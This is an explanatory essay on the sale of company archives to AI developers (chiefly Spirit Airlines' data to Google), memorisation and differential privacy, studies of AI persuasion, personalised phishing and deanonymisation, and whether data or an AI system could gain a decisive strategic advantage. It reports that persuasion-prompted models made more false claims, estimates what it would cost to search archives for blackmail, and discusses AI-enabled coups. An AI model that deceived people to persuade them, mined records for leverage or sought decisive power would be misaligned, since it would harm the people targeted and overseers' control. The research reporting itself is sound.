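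Developers want these records because public text seldom shows how office work gets done. 科创板日报 gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. An IT ticket records the complaint, the chat shows engineers discussing the cause, an email gives the solution, and the code repository contains the change that fixed the problem. A model meant to do office jobs can learn more from these records than from a manual that describes only the correct procedure.

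Buyers can train a model on the text directly or use it to build simulated workplaces, like the PC shop described earlier. Gizmodo cites a report that Anthropic's leaders discussed spending up to $1 billion on such simulations. An archive's value depends heavily on its content. Nick Heiner, who leads this work at Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that an archive with only Slack messages can be more valuable than one that also includes email and calendars, if its conversations are varied and in-depth.

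The prices reflect what buyers expect the data to do, and those expectations may be wrong. MIT Technology Review noted that no company has released tests comparing real workplace data with the alternatives. Small sets of expert tasks greatly improved models in earlier experiments, but those tasks came with ways to mark the answers, which a raw archive lacks.

Failed companies are willing to sell their archives partly because nobody can use a closed company's passwords, or the lowest price it would accept, against it. But an old disciplinary case can still embarrass a former employee after the company has closed. Former employees probably won't get any of the money either, since the proceeds of such sales typically go to senior creditors and investors, according to MIT Technology Review.

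### The Spirit Airlines auction

The largest known sale of this kind involves Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier that filed for bankruptcy protection in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026. It auctioned its internal data on 14 August. ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data* reports that bidding started at around $5 million. Google won with $10 million, and Mercor became the reserve buyer with a bid of $7.5 million. A third bidder, not named in the reports, also took part.

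PPC Land (2026) describes the court notice in detail and includes a schedule of what Spirit was selling and what it was holding back.

| Records | Quantity | In the August sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from 80,000 accounts, since 2018 | 100 million | Yes |
| Microsoft Teams chat records | 500 million | Yes |
| Lines of source code | about 30 million | Yes |
| Employees with personnel records, since 1986 | 175,658 | Yes |
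| Payroll records | 3.4 million | Yes |
| Observations of competitors' fares | 7.25 billion | Yes |
| Customer profiles | 97.5 million | No |
| Recordings of customers' calls | 30.9 million | No |

The contract also let Spirit sell its customer list, with each traveller's yearly spending, to hotel and travel companies. A hotel chain would want the names of the travellers who spend the most, whereas Google wanted examples of how an airline's staff do their jobs.

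Under the contract, a third party would remove personal details, at Google's expense, before Google received anything. The third party also had to preserve "referential integrity", the links between records. If it replaces the name of an employee called Maria with "Person 4,812", it has to use the same label for her in every email, time card and payroll record. The experiments with placeholders suggest that a model needs these links to follow who did what.

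The same links make it easier to identify the people whose names were removed. Suppose a former colleague remembers that Maria worked on three particular flights and then took six weeks off. If only one person's time cards match, the colleague can also tell which emails and pay records are Maria's. PPC Land notes that the contract used American standards for de-identification, and that European regulators adopted a stricter test in July 2026. Data fails the European test if somebody could draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from it, even without isolating that person's record or linking it to outside information.

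Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer quoted by PPC Land, points out that Google was resisting orders to share search data with rivals by arguing that nobody can truly anonymise it. Google has a commercial interest in both positions. Search queries may be harder to anonymise than work emails, but work emails contain plenty of private information too.

### What the union won

The August contract promised to remove anything that could identify a "consumer", but it didn't mention employees. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) criticise this omission in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*. They are lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief supporting the flight attendants' union. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Adding insult to injury’* that the union had objected within days of the auction, arguing that the protections did not adequately cover sensitive information.

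The court paused the sale on 19 August. The next day micro1, another supplier of training data, tried to outbid Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s attempt to buy Spirit Airlines’ data might come unstuck* (2026). Smalley's *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (2026) describes an October letter in which 121 members of Congress told the two companies that removing names "does not necessarily make a dataset anonymous". A court-appointed privacy ombudsman recommended approving the sale, but her review covered Spirit's 97 million customers and did not assess the risks to employees.

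Google agreed to new terms on 9 November. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google would not receive employees' health and medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, or identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the union, would review the de-identified data. Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* adds that before the contractor can certify the data, the assessor must examine the risk of someone identifying passengers or employees. Google also promised to keep the data confidential and not to try to identify anyone in it.

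The excluded records are among those that would give the most leverage over a former employee, but a model would learn very little about office work from a failed drug test. The price stayed at $10 million after Google gave up these records. This fits the idea that leverage and training value are mostly in different parts of an archive, although Google may have thought the records were not worth a longer dispute. The emails are harder to separate this way, because somebody may have discussed the failed drug test in the same thread as next week's crew schedule.

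Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. The union had announced a week earlier that it was dropping its objections, but its formal notice made this conditional on a final order that matched the agreed terms. As of 18 November, the written order had not been issued and nobody had confirmed the transfer, according to EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026).

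Some risk remains even if Google keeps its promises. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy startup, told Smalley that each time somebody copies, licenses or breaches a dataset, someone finds a way to connect the data points. The August contract allowed Google to pass the data to others who accepted the same ban on identifying people, and it did not limit how many times this could happen.

### The price of one message

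It isn't clear how many emails Google is buying. The August schedule lists 100 million, and news reports still used that figure in November. SmarterArticles, a blog, reports that a court filing released in November lists about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items.

Across 80,000 accounts and roughly eight years, 100 million emails would average about three per account per week, while 1.9 billion would average about eight per account per day. The second figure looks more typical of a mailbox in regular use, though many accounts may have been dormant for years. The two counts may also differ because an email to twenty people could count as one message or as twenty.

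| Count | Price per email | Price per email or Teams item |
|---|---|---|
| August: 100 million emails, 500 million Teams items | 10 cents | 1.7 cents |
| November: 1.9 billion emails, 664 million Teams items | 0.5 cents | 0.4 cents |

The true price per message is lower than these figures, because Google also paid for the code, the fare data and much else. But the archive may be worth well over $10 million to Google, which only had to outbid Mercor.

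Google is unlikely to want the messages only as extra text for pre-training. At 150 tokens each, the 600 million messages in the August count would total 90 billion tokens, or 0.6% of a 15-trillion-token dataset. By the scaling law, adding that much average text would lower the loss by about 0.0001. The price makes more sense if Google expects the records to help with office tasks, where a small dataset can matter far more.

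One message can be worth far more to someone who can use its specific contents. In the earlier example, the head of sales would pay up to $30,000 to keep the stake in the supplier secret. That is 300,000 times the price of a Spirit email under the August count and 5.7 million times under the November count. The finance director's email would save the competitor $15 million, more than Google is paying for Spirit's entire archive.

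Those examples are invented, and nearly all real emails would be worth nothing to a blackmailer. But if one email in a million would bring in $30,000, Spirit's archive would contain $3 million of blackmail material by the August count and $57 million by the November count.

Finding these emails used to be the hard part of blackmail. At 10 cents per million tokens, a model could read 1.9 billion emails of 150 tokens each for about $28,500. The blackmailer would still have to identify the people, check the facts and get the victims to pay. Removing the names makes it harder to identify people but doesn't change the cost of the search.

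### What the weights retain

Google's promise not to identify anyone binds Google, but somebody else might use a model trained on the archive to recover parts that the model has memorised. Researchers often test for memorisation by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

To pass this test, the model has to assign a very high probability to every correct token. At 90% per token, it will produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time, and at 99%, about 61% of the time. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a model produces a passage once in 1,000 attempts on average, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting it at least once.

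Measured rates of memorisation vary widely. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2022 that GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training text. Memorisation increased with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and the length of the prompt. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to continue 50-token excerpts correctly at least half the time. It had memorised very little of most other books they tested.

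Unlike Harry Potter, most emails are not all over the web. Seeing a passage once seems to have only a small effect on a model, and in Speck and Shepard's experiment the effect of one extra passage soon decayed. But office email repeats text whenever a reply quotes an earlier message. If the finance director writes to eight board members and four of them reply to everyone with the original message quoted, the $40 million figure appears 45 times across the nine mailboxes. Developers usually delete duplicates before training, which reduces memorisation, but they can miss messages that differ only in the reply at the top.

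The competitor would still have trouble using a price floor that a model had memorised. The competitor would have to guess roughly how the email begins, and even a model that had never seen the email would produce a plausible figure. If 1,000 attempts gave forty different prices, the competitor couldn't tell which came from the archive. Memorisation is more dangerous when the attacker can check the output, as with a password, or already has part of the record, such as a patient's name and date of birth.

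### A limit on what one record can reveal

Differential privacy addresses memorisation directly. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record, and let M be the training method, which includes some randomness. Training is differentially private if, for any set S of possible finished models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means the finished model would have been almost as likely without the record, so nobody can learn much about the record from the model. δ allows a very small chance that this limit fails.

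Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights, uses an ε of 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Since e² is about 7.4, someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a passage was in the training data could, in the worst case, become about 88% sure by studying the model.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers each passage of 1,024 tokens, not everything about a person. If ten passages contain the same secret, the limit for all ten is an ε of 20. The guarantee is then almost meaningless, since e²⁰ is about 485 million. A developer would need to treat all of an employee's messages as one record to protect that employee properly, and even this wouldn't cover what colleagues wrote about them.

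Differential privacy and removing names protect people in different ways. A patient with a very unusual illness may be easy to recognise in a file without names. Differential privacy would hide that patient if the story appeared in only one passage, even with the name left in, but it does little to hide a name that appears in thousands of passages. A developer who wants a model to learn skills from the data, but not information that gives leverage over people, has good reason to use both.

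The loss in capability is considerable. This table compares VaultGemma's published scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 68.0 | 73.8 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 62.3 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 73.0 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 |

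Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Its score on trivia, which requires knowing many separate facts, was almost three-quarters lower than Gemma 3's, while its score on physical common sense was only 8% lower. That pattern is what one would expect from a method that limits the effect of rare records. Privacy doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because Gemma 3 also learned from a larger model during training.

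Developers can reduce the loss of capability from differential privacy by training on public text without it and using it only for later training on sensitive records. The model then keeps the general knowledge it got from public text. With an archive like Spirit's, this approach would work much better for learning common office routines than for learning how a particular airline repaired a rare fault.

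### Reading a mailbox without training on it

None of these protections applies when a model reads a mailbox in its context. Suppose the pump maker is still in business and connects an AI assistant to its email. When somebody asks what price the board would accept, the assistant can search for the thread and quote the message with its date and sender. It will also find a message from this morning that changes the figure. A model trained on last year's archive would probably not have retained the original figure from among millions of messages, and its training data would not include the change.

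The company can't easily remove the names either, because the assistant needs them to address messages. Someone who wants leverage over the pump maker or its staff would usually gain far more from controlling the assistant than from having a copy of a model trained on the company's email.

The pump maker can cut off the assistant's access to the archive at any time, though it can't take back copies already made. It has less control over a model trained on the archive. Deleting emails doesn't remove what the weights have retained, and the only sure way to do that is to retrain the model without those emails. If the weights were released openly, anyone who had downloaded them would still have the old version.

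### A chatbot that can disclose health records

American law has begun to deal with models that retain personal data. The Department of Justice rule cited earlier on location data, *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025), bars Americans and American companies from knowingly selling large sets of sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", or to people and companies with certain ties to them. It includes an example about a chatbot.

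In the example, the American subsidiary of a company based in such a country trains a chatbot in the United States on Americans' sensitive data. Although this isn't its main purpose, the chatbot can reproduce health data from its training when prompted. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The rule prohibits this, even though the licence doesn't mention the data, because the subsidiary knew or should have known that subscribers could get the data from the chatbot.

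According to the example, licensing a chatbot trained on sensitive data "may not necessarily" give access to the training records. The sale in the example is illegal because this chatbot can disclose them. The example doesn't settle whether the company could license a second chatbot, trained on the same records with differential privacy, if tests found no memorisation. A company that never tested its chatbot might still break the rule, because the standard includes what the company should have known.

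The example doesn't specify how easily a chatbot must disclose the data. A model that recites a patient's file on request clearly meets the description, but one that produces a correct line once in 10,000 attempts, among many false ones, is a harder case. Removing the names before training wouldn't necessarily help the company, because the rule's definition of bulk sensitive data includes anonymised and encrypted records.

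The case would be much simpler if the subsidiary connected the chatbot to a live patient database and let its parent company ask questions. The chatbot could then read the health records in its context, so the parent would have access to them whether or not the weights had retained anything.

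## Whether personal data makes AI persuasion and deception work better

A model that can search the pump maker's mailbox can learn the age, politics and worries of almost everyone who writes to the company. Salespeople, campaigners and fraudsters have long assumed that such facts make a message more effective. But a capable model can already write a good message to a stranger, so personal data helps only if it improves on that message.

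*Personalisation* means fitting a message to facts about its recipient, and it helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose a campaign has two arguments. Half of its audience would move 10 points after hearing the first and 8 after hearing the second, and the other half the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument moves them 9 points on average, while sending each person the argument that works better on them moves them 10. If the first argument works better on everyone, personalisation adds nothing.

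### Nine minutes of political argument

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

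The team tried three ways of personalising. The simplest was to put the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it in the model's context. The team also trained models on data that included participants' opinions, their reasons and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Finally, it trained a separate scoring model that used all of this information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

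Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5 points that models achieved without it. None of the three personalisation methods added more than 1 point. Several other changes had larger effects.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal facts about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
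| Persuasion training, open-weight models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Persuasion training, leading commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.59 | 10.6 |

The persuasion training in the table used a scoring model that had learned from 56,283 conversations with other people. For each turn, it chose among at least 12 possible replies. On open-weight models, this training data increased persuasion about five times as much as facts about the person in the conversation did. One small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. But on the leading models, the gain was only slightly larger than the gain from personal facts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because these models' replies vary less, which leaves the scoring model less to choose between.

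The instruction to supply evidence worked by getting models to make factual claims about the issue, and the more checkable claims a model made, the more persuasive it tended to be. Many of the claims were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was given this instruction, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

One likely reason for the small effect of personal data is that a model can learn about people by talking to them. The average conversation had seven turns, enough for someone to mention that they rent their flat or distrust the government. The comparison was therefore between a model that had some facts in advance and one that could learn similar facts during the conversation.

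### GPT-4 against human debaters

Discussions of AI persuasion often cite a much larger number, from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of moving the participant towards its side than a human opponent without it.

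Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance is 50%, the odds are 1, and raising them by 81% gives a chance of about 64%. The 81% combines the effect of the facts with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Dividing the unrounded figures, 1.812 by 1.219, gives 1.49, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%.

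The original paper reported this 49% as statistically significant because of a calculation error. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) gives a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, with P = 0.07, so the true effect of the facts could be zero or very large. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to from their headline numbers. Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with personal facts to an AI without them, and the comparable figure from the debates is 49%, not 81%. The debates also had only 150 participants in each of the two GPT-4 groups. The tasks differed too, since the debaters had to defend a randomly assigned side, while the British participants were free to say what they thought. Arguing for a side tends to make people believe in it more, and the debaters moved towards their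 assigned side in every group except the one facing GPT-4 with personal facts.

A later paper, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to doubt that the personal facts had much effect. In its experiment, 835 people received short texts on ten topics on which opinions had moved most in the debates. GPT-4 personalised its texts for each reader, but they changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. A small model that had already trained on conspiracy websites became more persuasive after further training on persuasive arguments. All the AI texts were personalised, so the experiment can't measure what personalisation added, but personalisation evidently wasn't enough to make GPT-4's texts more persuasive than the neutral one.

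Without personal facts, GPT-4 performed about as well as humans, which is typical of the field. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies comparing AI and human persuaders and found no overall difference, though the results varied widely.

### When the facts are wrong

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) studied donations, which cost people a little money, unlike changing an opinion in a survey. Participants received a 10-cent bonus and saw six short appeals from cancer charities. Some appeals were generic, some matched the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and others matched somebody quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post for young, secular, left-leaning women.

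In the first experiment, which had 658 participants, personalised appeals raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched appeals, which were aimed at the wrong sort of person, raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, personalised appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The second experiment used the same AI-written posts as the first, but its human-written posts came from people who shared the target's profile. Its result is therefore weak evidence that AI personalisation in particular works, and its participants rated the AI's personalised and generic posts as equally persuasive.

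The possibility of mistakes matters to anyone who buys or guesses personal data. Suppose that a correct detail raises the response by g, a wrong one lowers it by ℓ, and the sender is right with probability a. Personalising beats sending a generic message only if

a > ℓ/(g + ℓ)

If g and ℓ are equal, the sender has to be right more than half the time for personalising to be worthwhile. The donations in the second experiment give g = 2.6 and ℓ = 0.1, so being right 4% of the time would be enough. But correct details did not improve participants' ratings of the AI posts, and wrong ones lowered them by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, so by this measure no level of accuracy would make personalising worthwhile.

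### Persuading without a plan

Knowing a target's preferences can determine whether persuasion succeeds when the target can't be charmed. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. Revealing nothing leaves the target with its first choice, and revealing everything leads it to another proposal the persuader doesn't want. To win, the persuader has to work out which facts to reveal, given what the target already knows and cares about.

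OpenAI's o3 model first played against a simple program that always picked the best proposal based on the information it had. When o3 could see the program's preferences and information, it won 65% of the time. When it had to ask for them, it won 6% of the time, no better than revealing facts at random. Human persuaders did about equally well either way, winning 22% of their games when they could see the preferences and information and 29% when they had to ask.

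The advantage largely disappeared when people replaced the program and acted as someone with assigned preferences. o3 won 51% of these games without seeing the target's preferences, and seeing them made no statistically significant difference, although there were only 78 games. People may have volunteered what they wanted, which the program never did, or responded to rhetoric that the program ignored. In another experiment, which used people's real opinions, o3 outperformed human persuaders, but its lead was statistically clear only when persuaders could see the target's answers to survey questions.

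The pump maker's board might behave more like the program than like these participants. A board that has settled on a price floor, and whose lawyers have told it to say nothing, gives a persuader little to use, so facts from inside the company could help much more than personal data would in a chat about politics.

A model can also gather data on someone while it talks to them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. Before they learned that the chatbot could receive these measurements, they rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it received them and 2.33 when it didn't. However, the chatbot that received the measurements was also instructed to judge the person's state and adapt its tone, and those instructions alone might have made it more persuasive.

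### Personalised phishing

Phishing messages are meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up information. The recipient only has to believe that the message is genuine, not change their mind. Personal details could plausibly help more with phishing than with political argument, since a stranger is less likely to know them.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on 7,741 people at a university as part of its security training. About 10.0% clicked the link in emails that AI personalised with public information, compared with 3.7% for generic AI emails and 4.1% for generic emails written by humans. Humans also wrote 100 personalised emails, and 24.2% of the recipients clicked.

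The nearly threefold advantage of the personalised AI emails is partly due to who received them. They went to people with some public information online, whereas most generic emails seem to have gone to people without any. The gap is smaller among people with similar amounts of public information.

| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by humans |
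|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| All recipients | 10.0% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

In the first two groups, personalised AI emails got about 1.7 times as many clicks as generic ones. This comparison is rough, because probably only a few hundred people in the three groups received generic emails, but it suggests that personalisation helps less than the overall averages imply.

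The people with the most public information clicked the least. They may have been more cautious, but the emails to them also followed the facts in their profiles less closely. The success of the human-written emails suggests that the models, which were small and ran on the researchers' own hardware, made poor use of the information they had, though the humans may also have found better information. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, argues that the true effect is probably larger, because participants knew about the study and had received security training. But if the training taught people to recognise generic phishing in particular, the study would overstate how effective personalisation is on untrained people.

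A smaller experiment, with only 101 participants, suggests that a message needn't be tailored to one person to succeed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails personalised by AI, compared with 12% in a control group. Emails written by human experts had the same click rate as the AI emails, although the experts had only partly personalised them, by describing a project broad enough to suit many research interests.

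More detail can also make people suspicious. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (*Engineered Persuasion*, 2026) showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. The participants knew the emails were fake and said what they would do. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% when the email mentioned only their workplace to 43.0% when it also used their name, job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. The two levels in between were not clearly more effective than the lowest.

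When participants explained their ratings, 109 of their 329 comments about personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant, whose email mentioned lesson plans, replied, "I don't do lesson plans". The participants had supplied the facts about their jobs themselves, so the model probably made up many of the wrong details despite having correct information.

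*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a pattern more favourable to the attacker. Across participants' ratings of 35 AI-written emails, those that seemed more personalised also tended to seem less suspicious (correlation −0.49). This may partly reflect writing quality, because a well-written email could score better on both.

### Working out the facts from public text

A capable model may not need to be given personal data about someone if it can infer that data from what they have posted. According to *SPARC* (2026), Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could infer personal traits from real Reddit profiles without having memorised them. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) finds that models can also infer political views, and do so much more accurately when they combine guesses from many of a person's posts.

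Current models are very good at collecting facts people have stated outright. In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), an AI system went through the social media accounts of 14 participants. About 98% of the facts it extracted were correct, and it found about 97% of the facts it should have. Most of its misses came from the participant who posted the most. It did worse on traits it had to infer by combining several posts, especially the direction of someone's career.

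Models also make up traits for users. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and treats unsupported guesses about users as a general problem across developers. Given the penalty for wrong details, using a profile that is half guesswork could be worse than using no profile.

Models can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymous text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), got 25 wrong and mostly declined to guess for the rest, at $1 to $4 per person. Most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying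 to hide. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users' accounts across film forums while keeping 99% of the matches correct, they could match only 2.8%.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published with some details redacted. It appears to have identified nine, though the researchers could not fully verify this. Removing names from a company's archive may therefore protect its staff less than it used to. The researchers think a skilled investigator could spot the same clues, but that AI lowers the cost of finding them.

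These abilities reduce the advantage of owning a file of ordinary facts. A political campaign that once had to buy data on voters' ages and views could have a model infer much of it, although the experiments suggest that such facts add little to persuasion. But a model can't infer facts that leave no public trace. For example, it couldn't deduce from the finance director's posts about sailing that the pump maker would accept $40 million for its factory.

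### Secrets, long relationships and powerful targets

None of these experiments gave a model a real secret about its target. The personal data included details such as age, politics, job duties and public web pages. The results therefore provide little evidence about blackmail, which works without changing anyone's opinion, or about what a persuader could do with somebody's medical records or private messages.

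The contact was also brief. Donors read posts of at most 280 characters, and the political conversations took minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month later, roughly 40% of the effect remained, but nobody had talked to them in the meantime. An assistant that has worked with someone for two years might know which arguments have persuaded them before, when they are tired and whose advice they trust. Such knowledge could help it persuade them far more than a few survey answers would, or it could add little to what a good model learns in the first ten minutes of a conversation.

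Finally, the participants were mostly paid volunteers and university staff. Czybik and colleagues describe an earlier project that generated phishing emails for more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, but the researcher never sent them. A minister may be harder to reach than a volunteer and more used to resisting persuasion, but can give away far more. Good evidence on such targets is unlikely to come from open research. Francia and colleagues chose a survey with fake emails because sending real ones that named people's coworkers could have caused harm, and an ethics board would object more strongly to a study that used real secrets to target a minister.

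## Which kind could give a strategic advantage

Some writers on AI fear that a government, a company or an AI system could gain enough of a lead to overrule everyone else. This would be a much larger harm than a phishing email that costs a company a lot of money. Data could contribute to such a lead by making a model more capable, or by giving its holder power over the people who might resist.

A *strategic advantage* is a lead that lets its holder get its way against opposition. It is *decisive* if no coalition could stop the holder. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive advantage as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) is more specific and requires the holder to be able to counter every possible move by its opponents.

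Whether a lead is decisive depends on what everyone else has. A technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. Domination can also be much harder than threatening destruction, because the winner may have to withstand later attacks. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even superhuman AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

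### Three conditions

Data can give a strategic advantage only if it meets three conditions. Rivals must be unable to get the same data or a substitute. Its effect must be large enough to change who wins. The effect must also last long enough for the holder to turn it into something more durable, such as money, computing power, weapons or control of an institution.

The competitor who reads the pump maker's email meets all three on a small scale. No other bidder knows about the $40 million limit, and knowing it saves the competitor $15 million. The secret has to last only until the two sides sign a contract, because after that the competitor owns the factory even if the whole industry reads the email.

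Taking over the world would require a far larger effect. KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One participant objected that the team might need to control only a small part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the most realistic route of this sort was a sudden change in which resources matter. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then have 90%, though he thought this fairly unlikely.

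### The case for training data

Skills that a model learns from training data are useful against every opponent, including those whose secrets nobody has stolen. They also accumulate, because each round of training builds on the last. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, lists weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence among the most dangerous capabilities, and a model could excel at all four without private information about anyone.

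Even a short lead might give a strategic advantage if AI improves very quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that a lead of "mere months" could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. If AI systems take over AI research and make it ten times faster, a developer three months ahead of a rival on the same path would lead by the equivalent of 30 months of progress at the normal pace. A secret dataset that gave a developer that three-month lead could matter a great deal.

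However, rivals can catch up without the dataset, for example by licensing similar text, simulating tasks or distilling the leader's model. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. That gap reflects computing power and methods as well as data, so it doesn't measure the contribution of data alone. But anyone who can run the best open-weight models can have the skills that the best closed models had a few months earlier, without collecting any data.

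A rival could also steal the finished model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that major AI labs probably won't soon be secure enough to prevent this, and that competitors who steal a model's weights can catch up if they are skilled enough to use and improve it. They would benefit from a secret training set without seeing it. The paper also suggests that there may be no single decisive step in capability, and that slow progress in robotics could delay the manufacture of new weapons.

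A more capable model does not automatically make its owner more powerful. *Superintelligence 8* describes computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. According to *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), a small lead is usually not enough for decisive power because competitors keep developing their own strengths.

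These replies are persuasive if AI progress stays fairly steady, but much less so if it suddenly speeds up. Even then, the advantage would go to whoever was ahead at the time, and they might be ahead because of better chips or researchers. Training data would be the source of a decisive advantage only if it had put them ahead.

### The forecast that China's data would win

The best-known prediction that data would decide the AI race came from Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China. *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (Barrett, 2018) reports his argument that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, which would favour China, with its 1.4 billion people and phone-based economy. At an Asia House conference in Singapore, Lee said that "there is no data like more data" and that China had 10 times as many takeaway meals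 as the United States, 50 times as many mobile payments and 300 times as many shared bicycles.

Lee compared data to oil and called China the new Saudi Arabia. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US* summarises a talk in which he predicted that China could surpass the United States in business AI in as few as two years.

Matt Sheehan challenged the comparison with oil in *Much Ado About Data* (2019), a paper for MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. He divided data into five dimensions and compared the two countries on each. The scores below come from the South China Morning Post's report on the paper, *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*

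| Dimension | Ahead in 2019 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Neither | WeChat had 1.1 billion users, mostly in China, while Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide |
| Depth (how much of each user's life the data covers) | China | Phones recorded meals, bicycle trips and appointments |
| Quality | United States | Records were more accurate and more often digital |
| Diversity | United States | American companies had users in many countries |
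| Access | China | Cities shared data from public cameras with companies |

Sheehan called these judgements relatively subjective. China's two strengths are especially useful for dealing with identified people. Sheehan explains that deep data lets a company tailor recommendations to a particular user, and that face-recognition companies worked with the police to track China's Uighur minority. A billion meal orders can help an app predict what somebody will order, but they are unlikely to help a model write software.

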